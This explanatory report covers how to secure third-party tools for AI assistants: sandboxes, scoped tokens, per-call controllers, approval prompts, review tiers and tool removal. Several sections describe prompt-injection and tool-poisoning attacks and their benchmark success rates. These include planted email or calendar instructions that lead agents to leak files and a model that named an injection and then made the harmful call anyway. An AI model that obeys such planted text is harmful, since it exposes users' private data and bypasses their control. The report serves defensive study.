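### A restricted process against a container

Containers and restricted processes rely on the same kernel, which enforces their limits with many of the same features. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that needs neither a container nor administrator rights. It combines two kernel features, Landlock for restricting file access and seccomp for filtering system calls, with a supervising program that makes decisions while the tool runs. Sandlock denies a tool access to every folder the user hasn't listed, whereas the Claude Code sandbox allows reading most of the disk by default.

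Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders or contact an unlisted address, and Sandlock enforced the rules in all ten. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup, and the total time with Docker was about 44 times as long as with Sandlock. A database program ran at full speed in Sandlock but at about 76% of full speed in Docker. Sandlock can limit a tool to certain pages of a website as well as certain addresses, though for encrypted traffic the tool has to trust a certificate that lets Sandlock read that traffic.

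Sandlock's developers tested it with ten checks, which can't show how it would hold up against a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM where hostile customers share a machine. Sandlock also requires Linux 6.12 or later.

A container is easier to set up safely than a restricted process when a tool needs few files, because the container starts with an empty file system. It also includes the right versions of a server's libraries. A restricted process suits a tool that has to use programs already on the machine, if someone has written careful rules for it.

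### One weather tool in five arrangements

Suppose a weather server written by a stranger fetches forecasts but also tries to steal files. To fetch forecasts, it needs its own API key and a connection to one weather service. The restricted process in the table can't open the user's home folder and can contact only that service. The locked-down container has a read-only image, no mounted folders and an account with few rights. The virtual machine has unrestricted network access and can read one project folder that the user has shared with it.

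| Arrangement | What the tool can read | What it can change | What it can contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain process | All the user's files, including SSH keys | All the user's files, including startup scripts | Any address |
| Restricted process | System files, its own folder and its API key | Its own folder | The weather service |
| Default container | Its image and its API key | Files inside the container | Any internet address and often the local network |
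| Locked-down container | Its image and its API key | A small temporary folder | The weather service |
| Virtual machine | The virtual disk, the project folder and its API key | The virtual disk and the project folder | Any internet address |

The default container protects the SSH keys, but the tool can still send its API key to a stranger or scan an office network for unprotected devices. The virtual machine has the strongest barrier but still exposes the project, because its user shared the folder and left a way to send its contents out. The locked-down container exposes less unless the attacker has a working kernel exploit. With such an exploit, a tool in any of the first four arrangements could take over the host, while a tool in the virtual machine would usually need another flaw to escape.

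If the user mounts the home folder in the default container, perhaps so the server can save its forecasts, the server can also read the SSH keys and send them out. The restricted process prevents both, so here it is safer than the container. Users should therefore decide which files and addresses a tool needs before choosing an arrangement that can enforce those limits. A virtual machine's extra barrier is most worthwhile for code from strangers, or on a machine that holds other people's data. Even with the tightest limits, the server can still return a false forecast or plant instructions in its results.

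## Damage a tool can do with the access it was given

A sandbox limits what a tool can reach, but a useful tool usually needs access to something valuable, such as a mailbox or a customer database. The sandbox can't distinguish legitimate use of that access from theft. Limiting the damage from misuse requires granting the tool less access and checking what it does with the access it has.

### An email tool in a perfect container

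Suppose a user runs an email server in a flawless container. The server can't access the user's files and can contact only the mail provider. It holds a token from the provider, which it needs to read the mailbox and send messages.

If the server is malicious, it can use the token to forward every message to a stranger or email the user's customers a false bank account number. The container allows this because the server contacts only the mail provider, which the rules permit. The traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary firewall detects the same kind of connection whether the server is sending one meeting invitation or ten years of correspondence.

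An email server that isn't malicious can also cause harm by passing on an attacker's message. If the message tells the assistant to find the user's tax return and attach it to a reply, the assistant may fetch the document with a file tool, which runs outside the container under its own permissions, and then send it with the email tool. Both tools work as intended. AgentBound's containers missed the puppet attack on cryptocurrency transfers for much the same reason.

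### Data that has already left

A sandbox on the user's machine protects even less against a remote tool, because the tool's code runs elsewhere. If a connector summarises contracts, for example, its developer's servers receive the text of each contract. The developer can store the text, sell it or lose it in a breach, and no setting on the user's computer can prevent that.

When a user disconnects a remote connector, Anthropic deletes that connector's tokens from its own vault. This ends Claude's access to the account through that connection, but it doesn't delete data the connector's developer already has, which is subject to the developer's own privacy policy. Users have more control before sharing data. For example, someone who needs one clause of a contract explained can send only that clause.

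### Tokens that allow less

The most direct way to limit the email tool is to give it a token with fewer permissions. Many services divide access into named permissions called scopes, such as reading or sending mail, and a tool that only searches a mailbox doesn't need the scope for sending. But users can't always restrict a tool to the scopes it needs. If a connector doesn't specify its scopes, Claude requests those that the service's sign-in system publishes, which Anthropic says may be broader than necessary.

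Scopes are also coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a scope such as email.send doesn't specify the task, the recipient or what the message may contain. A tool given a token to send one invoice can therefore usually send anything to anyone until the token expires. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but a malicious tool that already holds the token may need only a few seconds to do damage.

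*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a program called a broker stands between agents and their tools. When one agent hands part of a job to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only that part and works only for the receiving agent. The broker checks the token at every call, whatever the model has decided. As a result, nobody else can use a stolen token, and a hijacked agent has only the access for its own part of the job. This works only if somebody defines the part narrowly, because a token for "handling the inbox" would still allow most of the harm in the email example.

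### Keys that the tool never holds

A proxy outside the sandbox can add the real key to a request after the tool has sent it, as in *Tracekit Box*. Anthropic suggests this design for deployments that need extra protection, and Docker's sandboxes use it for the key to the agent's model provider.

Withholding keys from a skill also prevents it from leaking them by accident. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they identified. Developers often print values while debugging, and agent software puts the printed text, including any keys, into the model's context.

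But the proxy doesn't limit what the tool does with the service. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a commercial product, Corvic Security Vault, and found that an agent could complete calls without holding a reusable credential. It lists least privilege and the authorization of individual actions among the remaining risks.

### Leaks through permitted addresses

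Egress lists, which restrict the outside addresses a program may contact, have a similar weakness. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) generated 91 variants of malicious tools. An egress list stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's own address but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one.

The main example in one study is a tool that reads text from scanned documents. In one call, it processes a salary sheet and secretly keeps a copy. In a later call, it receives an invoice that it is allowed to send to an outside text-recognition service, and it adds the salary sheet to that request. The researchers ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts the files and addresses a tool can use. In its strongest configuration, MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted address, but it let the salary sheet through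 with the invoice every time.

Aun and colleagues propose running each call in copies of the tool that have never held user data. Each copy receives only the data that its destination may see. For example, a copy that contacts a text-recognition service never receives a salary sheet that the service may not see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the defences they compared it with leaked in 5.9–74.5% of runs. Calls that needed only one copy took 10–49 milliseconds.

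This method requires an organisation to label its data and decide which services may see data with each label. That is a lot of work for an ordinary office, and it wouldn't fix the email example. The mail provider is allowed to see all the user's mail, so a malicious tool could still use it to send a message to the wrong person.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Some tools are dangerous mainly because of the other tools in the same session. Together they can supply what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Pandey and colleagues found this combination in 628 skill listings. An attacker needs all three, so removing any one of them stops the attack.

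The Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes a calendar server used alongside a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Researchers put instructions in a calendar event's description, and the assistant could then carry them out with the code tool.

Splitting work into sessions with different access helps limit the damage. A user who wants to research suppliers online and also analyse confidential accounts can do the research in a session with no access to the accounts, and the analysis in a session with no web access. A malicious web page may still hijack the first session, but it cannot steal the accounts from there.

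Email is harder to separate because a single email tool can supply all three elements. The mailbox holds private data, strangers can write to it, and the tool can send messages. The user can remove the outward channel by letting the assistant draft messages but not send them. Web access needs similar care because an assistant can send data out by including it in the address of a page it requests.

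Information can also cross between sessions. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) warns that an assistant with lasting memory may store planted text in one session and retrieve it in another. A user who pastes notes from the web session into the accounts session can also carry over an attacker's instructions. Some research systems control such transfers. According to *TraceGrant* (2026), IsolateGPT separates applications and checks what passes between them, while FIDES labels data and applies rules to those labels before an agent takes a consequential action.

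### Rules checked at every call

Most assistants that ask for permission ask the user to approve a whole tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that wants to email a financial report. If the user chooses "Always Allow", the assistant can then send any file to any recipient without asking. The researchers' software, ConLeash, instead lets the user approve a boundary, such as sending files from one folder to one recipient. It then checks what each call reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes.

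On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through automatically and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had approved. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. Each check took 8.2 milliseconds. ConLeash relies on the servers not being malicious. It checks the call that the assistant makes, but not what the tool does afterwards.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) presents a benchmark for checks of this kind. It compares two controllers that decide whether a call may go ahead. One, called HCP, records tasks and the data they use, and the other is a simpler gateway with an access list. Both check who is calling, what the call would do, which file or address it would affect and whether the permission is still valid. Text in a tool's description can't create a permission, and a user's approval can't replace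 a missing one.

The main test used 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate jobs.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate jobs completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checks on calls | 18 | 25 |
| Basic connection checks, with every approval prompt accepted | 11 | 24 |
| The same checks, with high-risk prompts declined | 3, and 1 unclear | 14 |
| HCP or the gateway | 0 | 25 |

Liu wrote both the attacks and the rules, so the perfect scores mostly confirm that the controllers work as designed. The middle rows are more informative. In those rows, declining the risky prompts stopped most of the attacks that got through when someone accepted every prompt, but it also stopped 11 of the 25 legitimate jobs.

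In a second test, live models worked on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, while reading instructions planted by an attacker. An OpenAI model never attempted what the attacker wanted. A DeepSeek model achieved four of the attacker's goals, including a money transfer, when nothing checked its calls. With the controllers in place, it made ten calls that served the attacker, and the controllers blocked them all. Three other models, tested on 24 new tasks, made no such attempts.

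The controllers also interfered with ordinary work. In the follow-up, on tasks with no planted instructions, models completed 68 of 69 without controls, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP. The permissions came from a reference solution to each task, so they were about as accurate as permissions can be. When a real user asks an assistant to "sort out my trip", nobody has a list of the right bookings in advance, so the rules will have to be looser or will block more ordinary work.

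In a third test, with real MCP servers, the per-call rules blocked writing to an unlisted file but let the assistant copy a secret into a permitted file or send it to a permitted web address. Liu tried two remedies.

- A session budget refuses to send anything out after the assistant has read something sensitive. This stopped the leaks, but it also blocked an unrelated note.
- A handle is a reference that the assistant can pass to another tool without seeing the contents. Handles stopped the leaks and let the unrelated note through, but they didn't help if the assistant already knew the secret.

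Both remedies failed when the secret had no label or the wrong one.

These checks add too little delay to justify leaving them out. Copying a file, which takes two tool calls, took a median of 2.28 milliseconds without a controller. The gateway added 0.03–0.10 milliseconds, and HCP added 0.26–0.31. By comparison, the OpenAI model in the AgentDojo test took 4.6 seconds to answer a typical request.

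### What models do when nothing checks the call

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents use real privileges. Its test system, GrantBox, connects an agent to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for cloud systems, email, files and other services. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious instructions that each included a plausible reason. GrantBox inserted the malicious instructions into the agents' work as if they came from outside content, which gave 500 attack cases for each model in each of two working modes.

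The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average. Agents that decided each step as they went followed the attacker in 90.55% of cases, and agents that made a plan first did so in 79.05%. Planning reduced Gemini 3 Flash's rate the most, from 94.6% to 74.6%, perhaps because an instruction that isn't in the plan is easier to recognise as foreign. DeepSeek-v3's rate rose slightly with planning.

The researchers tested GPT-5 and other models that newer ones have since replaced, and they did not test any defences. The figures show how much damage can result when an agent has broad access and only the model's judgment limits what it does.

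*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 more recent models in July 2026. The tests used 12 setups, nearly all of them frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. In 45 attacks, a malicious server offered tools with poisoned descriptions alongside a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid trials, but the success rate varied greatly between models.

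| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

A success here usually means the agent made a call the attacker wanted. The planted secret reached the attacker's test server in only 255 trials, about 2.8% of the valid ones. This figure probably understates the danger, because many of the other calls went to dummy tools that recorded the request and sent nothing on. The attack texts were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep rewriting a description until it worked on a particular model.

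The framework mattered much less. Nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23% and 26%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions. A model's own comments weren't a reliable safeguard. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven complete applications and found that five ran no fixed checks on tool descriptions. They conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their tests can't establish this, because all but one of the applications used the same model. The tests do show that applications differ, and an application can add protection by asking the user to approve a call before it runs.

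### Who decides when to ask

Applications can use a tool's read-only and destructive hints to decide when to show that prompt. If a tool has no hints, the protocol's default is to assume it may be destructive.

The tool's author supplies the hints because the author knows what the code does, while the application receives only a name, a description and a list of inputs. An author can lie, so the Model Context Protocol requires applications to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's developers advise using network controls or a sandbox wherever a user needs a guarantee.

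*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits and found that 32 had no step for approving tool calls by default, including 16 of the 25 applications. Only Codex's command-line version used the destructive hint to decide whether to ask for approval. The researchers also estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP Registry run without any confirmation step of their own.

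Some servers require the argument confirm=true before they delete anything, but the model can set it itself. In tests with planted instructions that didn't mention the argument, models still completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions.

When Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs required no approval from a person. If every application asked for approval of every tool not marked as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%, made up of destructive tools that their authors had marked as safe. But unnecessary prompts would also become more common, rising from 32.5% to 82.6% of pairs involving tools that looked destructive but weren't.

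### Approving without reading

More permission prompts can make each one less effective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, but most of the requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in the same article, in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

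Anthropic used the results to justify showing fewer prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so they don't explain why the refusal rate fell.

Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for a careful reader. In Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline, Huang and colleagues found that users had to scroll sideways to see a tool call's full details, so an attacker could place stolen data out of view. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files.

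An application also shouldn't assume that someone who keeps clicking "allow" trusts the tool. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the person may be tired or under pressure to finish.

People seem to pay attention to some questions. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans appear less often, and users can judge them against what they wanted. Narrower options may also help. In a small study of 16 people, Li and colleagues found that participants granted limited lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the ordinary system. This suggests that some people choose "Always Allow" because they have no narrower option.

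Anthropic has largely replaced individual prompts in Claude Code with an automated check, which has been the default on most plans since August 2026. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers were shown, far more than the testers did, but it still let through 116 of 1,053. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A fixed rule is more dependable where someone can write one. For example, an email tool that can send only to the company's own addresses can't forward the mailbox to a stranger, even when the user is tired.

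## Combining review, isolation and removal in one policy

A company that connects dozens of tools needs a consistent way to choose among these controls. With a written policy, it can use a few facts about each tool to decide whether to refuse it, admit it or admit it with limits. The policy should also specify where the tool runs, which credentials it gets, when to review it again and how to remove it.

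### From facts to a decision

The reviewer needs to know what the tool can read, what it can change, who runs it, whether the company can inspect its code and how it updates. The first two determine how much harm the tool could do, and the rest determine how far the company can check and control it.

Microsoft's *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy* gives administrators similar criteria and varies the checks by where the server comes from. For example, a third-party server needs a vendor risk assessment, while an in-house server needs a review of its code and architecture.

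A company could sort its tools into three tiers.

- A low-access tool, such as a weather tool, reads only public information and changes nothing.
- A medium-access tool reads private data or makes changes that are easy to undo.
- A high-access tool can message outsiders, move money, permanently delete data or control live systems.

The decision then depends on the tier and on how much control the company has.

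| Access | Company has inspected and pinned the code | Known firm runs it remotely | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Admit | Admit | Admit with limits |
| Medium | Admit with limits | Admit with limits | Refuse |
| High | Admit with limits, after a full code review | Admit with limits, and a person approves each change | Refuse |

Even a tool in an "admit" cell gets the company's standard logging and, if it runs locally, the standard container. Limits are extra restrictions, such as blocked functions or a short list of permitted users. If the company's assistant can't enforce a limit that a tool needs, the company should refuse the tool.

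These boundaries are matters of judgment, and a hospital would probably set them more strictly than a design studio. Microsoft tells companies to decide how often to review approved servers but doesn't suggest an interval. A reasonable start would be to review high-access tools every three months, medium-access tools every six months and low-access tools every year, with an earlier review whenever a tool changes.

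### Three tools compared

Suppose a company is considering a calendar connector with write access, a read-only server for its customer database and a community skill that runs a script to convert documents.

| | Remote calendar connector | Local database server | Community skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can read | The calendar, including strangers' invitations | Customer records | Anything the session can read |
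| Can change | Events and invitations, including to outsiders | Nothing, if its database account can't write | Any file the session can write to |
| Who runs it | An established software firm | The company | The user's assistant, using a stranger's script |
| Code open to inspection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Updates | Whenever the firm chooses | When the company installs a new version | On reinstallation, or when the script downloads a dependency |
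| Tier | High | Medium | Medium, once confined to a container |
| Decision | Admit with limits | Admit with limits | Refuse as published; admit a reviewed copy with limits |
| Where it runs | The firm's servers | A container that can contact only the database | A container with no network |
| Credentials | A token for the calendar only | A read-only database account | None |
| Next review | In three months, or when a description changes | In six months, or at each new version | In six months, or when someone wants a newer copy |

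The calendar connector is in the high tier because it can send invitations to outsiders. A person should approve each change, but the assistant can read events without asking. Anthropic says that administrators can set each tool to allow, ask or blocked in one managed version of Claude Desktop.

The company should enforce read-only access with a database account that can't write, even if the database server's author calls the server read-only. The account should also have access to only the columns that staff need.

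As published, the skill falls in the "neither" column. A reviewer can move it to the first column by reading the script and instructions, pinning the versions of its dependencies and recording a hash of the copy that staff will use. For a short script, this probably takes less time than debating whether to trust its author.

The calendar connector and the database server are dangerous together. A stranger's invitation can contain instructions, the database holds private data, and the connector can send that data out in another invitation. These three conditions make up the lethal trifecta. The policy therefore needs a rule about combinations, for example that a session with access to customer records can't also use the calendar. Approval prompts are a weaker remedy because people get tired of them.

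### The work of reviewing 60 tools

Two experienced researchers in the AgentBound study needed 20 minutes per manifest. At that rate, a company could write manifests for 60 tools in 20 hours. That time covers only listing the access each tool needs, not checking publishers, reading code closely, running scans and tests, or setting up containers and accounts. If 15 of the tools have high access and each takes another half day, the first round takes 80 hours in total.

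Reviewing updates takes much more time. If each of the 60 tools has a new release every two weeks and reading the changes in each release takes 20 minutes, reviewers need 10 hours a week, or about 520 hours a year.

The company could instead read every release of the 15 high-access tools and update the other 45 once a quarter. If each quarterly update takes 40 minutes to review because more has changed, the total falls to about 250 hours a year, or just under five hours a week. Urgent security fixes would add to the total because they can't wait for the end of the quarter. Remote tools would reduce it because the reviewer can see only their changed descriptions, but the company also learns less about them.

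At the two-week rate, dropping one unused tool saves nearly nine hours of review a year. Automated tests also help, such as the "ten-minute preflight" Microsoft gives its own developers to check a server's permissions, consent prompts and outgoing connections before they submit code. This works for servers a company writes itself, but a reviewer can't trust that an outside developer ran the test honestly.

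### Removing a tool step by step

A company may have to remove a tool quickly, so it should prepare before anything goes wrong.

1. **Keep an inventory.** For each tool, the company lists its version or address, its owner, the people and machines that use it, and its credentials. In the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency also recommends recording patch history and known security concerns.
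2. **Block the tool centrally.** An administrator adds it to the deny-list of every assistant the company uses and stops any copies that are still running. If a local tool may be malicious, the administrator also disconnects the affected machines from the network, without wiping them, because investigators may need the evidence.
3. **Revoke its tokens.** The administrator cancels them at the service that issued them. Staff also replace any other keys that the tool could read.
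4. **Check what it touched.** Investigators compare the assistant's logs with those of the online services, the firewall and the affected machines. They also look for changed settings and for scripts that keep running after removal, like those the tampered Claude Code extension installed.
5. **Tell affected users.** The company explains which versions were affected, what data the tool could reach and what people need to do. It also alerts the marketplace and any customers whose data may have leaked.

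The inventory is probably the hardest part, because staff may connect tools without telling anyone. In a survey commissioned by a security vendor and reported by TechInformed, 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about. The NSA recommends scanning the local network for unauthorised MCP servers. But a local server that communicates through standard input and output opens no network port, so the company also has to check individual laptops. Microsoft's stated goal is to combine records from laptops, code repositories and its network gateway in one catalogue.

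The tools' logs matter as much as the inventory. The NSA recommends recording each call's exact parameters and the identities involved, with hashes of the results where feasible. These records help investigators reconstruct the assistant's requests, but they don't cover what a local program did on its own.

Microsoft prefers a graded response, such as blocking a tool from making changes while still letting it read data. That suits a tool with a bug, but a tool that may be stealing data should lose all access immediately. Microsoft also rehearses shutdowns so that staff don't perform one for the first time during an incident.

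The original limits on a tool affect how much work it takes to remove. If the document skill turns out to be malicious, the company can delete its copies and check the converted files, with no tokens to revoke. If the calendar connector turns out to be malicious, the company has to revoke every user's token and work out which meetings, guests and notes the developer could have seen.

### Which operators can disable installed copies

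Removing a marketplace listing stops new installs but usually leaves existing copies in place. The table compares several operators and administrators.

| Where | What happens to installed copies |
| --- | --- |
| VS Code Marketplace | Microsoft can uninstall an extension from every copy of VS Code |
| Claude Desktop | Turning on an organisation's allow-list deletes installed extensions |
| Microsoft 365 | An administrator can block a tool for the whole organisation |
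| MCP Registry | They keep working when maintainers mark the entry as deleted |
| skills.sh | They stay on users' machines after a listing disappears |

It is unclear whether ClawHub can disable a skill after someone has installed it.

VS Code has used remote removal for years. In 2018, after attackers compromised a popular package called event-stream, Microsoft blocked extensions that depended on it and worked with their developers on updates (Maetzel, 2018, *Event-Stream Package Security Update*).

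In 2025, Microsoft went further with Material Theme – Free, an extension that changes the editor's colours. After researchers reported suspicious code in it, Microsoft banned the publisher and removed the extension from users' machines. The theme had about 3.9 million installs, according to SC Media's *VS Code theme with nearly 4M installs removed*. Microsoft later said the ban was a mistake and reversed it. Remote removal can stop an attack in hours, but a wrong decision also affects every user of the extension, so publishers need a quick way to appeal.

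Removal also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Checkmarx's *How we take down malicious Visual Studio Code extensions* describes a malicious extension published in May 2024 that stayed on the marketplace until September 2025. Microsoft removed it the day after Checkmarx reported it. Checkmarx warns that copies can survive in a company's own mirror or in another registry, so administrators need to check those too.

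According to Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist*, turning on the allowlist in Claude Desktop deletes all existing extensions, and users have to reinstall the ones the administrator permits. The list also doesn't prevent someone from tampering with an extension's files after installation. Microsoft has offered its central block only to customers in its Frontier program, so many companies may still have to block a tool separately in each product.

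### What official guidance recommends

Standards groups, companies and governments have all published advice on these controls. OWASP, an open community of security specialists, covers third-party servers in *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025). The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US wrote together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project gives its own advice in *Security Best Practices*.

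| Guidance | Approving a tool | Limiting a tool | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP project | Show the full launch command and ask for consent | Sandbox local servers | Requirements and advice for developers |
| OWASP | Secure discovery and an approval process | Sandboxing, least privilege and human oversight | Voluntary |
| Microsoft | Risk criteria, evidence and checks by source | Separate permissions for each agent | Advice to customers |
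| NSA | The company's strictest code audit | Operating-system sandbox and a filtering proxy | Advisory |
| Six agencies | Allow-list of tools and versions | Isolation, least privilege and gradual rollout | Advisory |

All five recommend limiting a tool's access to what its task requires. The NSA, Microsoft and the six agencies also recommend keeping records of approved tools and logging what they do.

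The NSA and Microsoft differ on where a tool should run. The NSA recommends preferring a local server for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. Microsoft recommends putting remote servers behind a gateway that checks and logs every call. A local server puts its developer's code on the company's machine, so using one is safe only if the company also follows the NSA's advice on sandboxing.

The guidance also differs on updates. The six agencies want companies to approve specific versions, which isn't possible with a remote connector. Microsoft's internal rules fit remote tools better, because a change to a tool's description triggers a new review.

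Guidance also differs on sandboxing. The MCP project requires applications with one-click setup of local servers to show the exact command and get the user's approval, but it only recommends sandboxing the server. OWASP's February 2026 guide for server developers requires them to use containers to keep sessions apart, according to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch.

Some of the advice is already becoming outdated, because the NSA wrote its sheet in May 2026 for the previous version of MCP. The sheet criticised the protocol for not specifying how to revoke tokens. The July 2026 version tightened authorization and removed protocol-level sessions, so companies should check the NSA's technical details against it. OWASP (2026) reports that it is still adding material and released an Agent Control Standard in September.

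Very little of this guidance is binding. CData's *The NSA Just Confirmed Enterprise Deployments are Outpacing Their Own Security* describes the NSA sheet as an advisory, not a compliance mandate. The MCP project's requirements apply to developers who want to follow the standard, but the project doesn't police their products. Mohiuddin, in an individual proposal to the Internet's main standards body, overstates the problem by arguing that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements, since its authorization rules forbid a server from accepting tokens issued for other services.

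Staff must follow their employer's policy, and developers must follow the terms of any directory that lists them. A company may also have duties under data-protection law and customer contracts, such as reporting a leak, whichever guidance it follows.

### Policies for different users

An individual has no security team, so the best policy is to connect few tools. A sensible rule is to use connectors run by the company whose service they reach, keep approval on for anything that sends or deletes, and avoid local servers from strangers unless they run in a container. Every few months, the user can disconnect unused tools and revoke their access in each online account's settings. It also helps to check, before installing a tool, how to remove it. In *No way to delete a personal marketplace from the UI*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that its menus let people add a personal plugin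 marketplace, but removing one required a typed command.

A company can use the full system of tiers, but it needs a named owner for each tool. It should grant access to each agent separately, as Microsoft recommends, so that approving the database server for the sales team doesn't also give everyone else's assistant access to it. The six agencies recommend starting with limited access and expanding it as staff learn how the agent behaves. A small firm that can't spare five hours a week for review could cut its list to ten tools and refuse high-access ones unless an established firm runs them.

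A hosting provider runs tools that its customers choose, so it can't judge whether each one suits the task. It should assume that some are malicious and put most of its effort into isolation, with a separate virtual machine for each customer and no shared credentials.

If the provider also hosts the assistant, a malicious server can attack the provider's network during sign-in. The server supplies a web address that points to an internal system, such as the cloud service that issues credentials to the provider's machines, and the assistant's application sends a request to that address. The MCP project requires developers of hosted applications to consider this risk and recommends that operators consider a proxy that blocks internal addresses.

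Hosted servers also need to keep customers' work separate. Under the July 2026 protocol, a server that stores data between calls, such as a shopping cart, gives the assistant a reference number, which the assistant sends back with each later request. The server has to check that the number belongs to the customer who sent it, or one customer could open another's cart. A provider also needs a way to stop one faulty tool for every customer at once while the other tools keep running.
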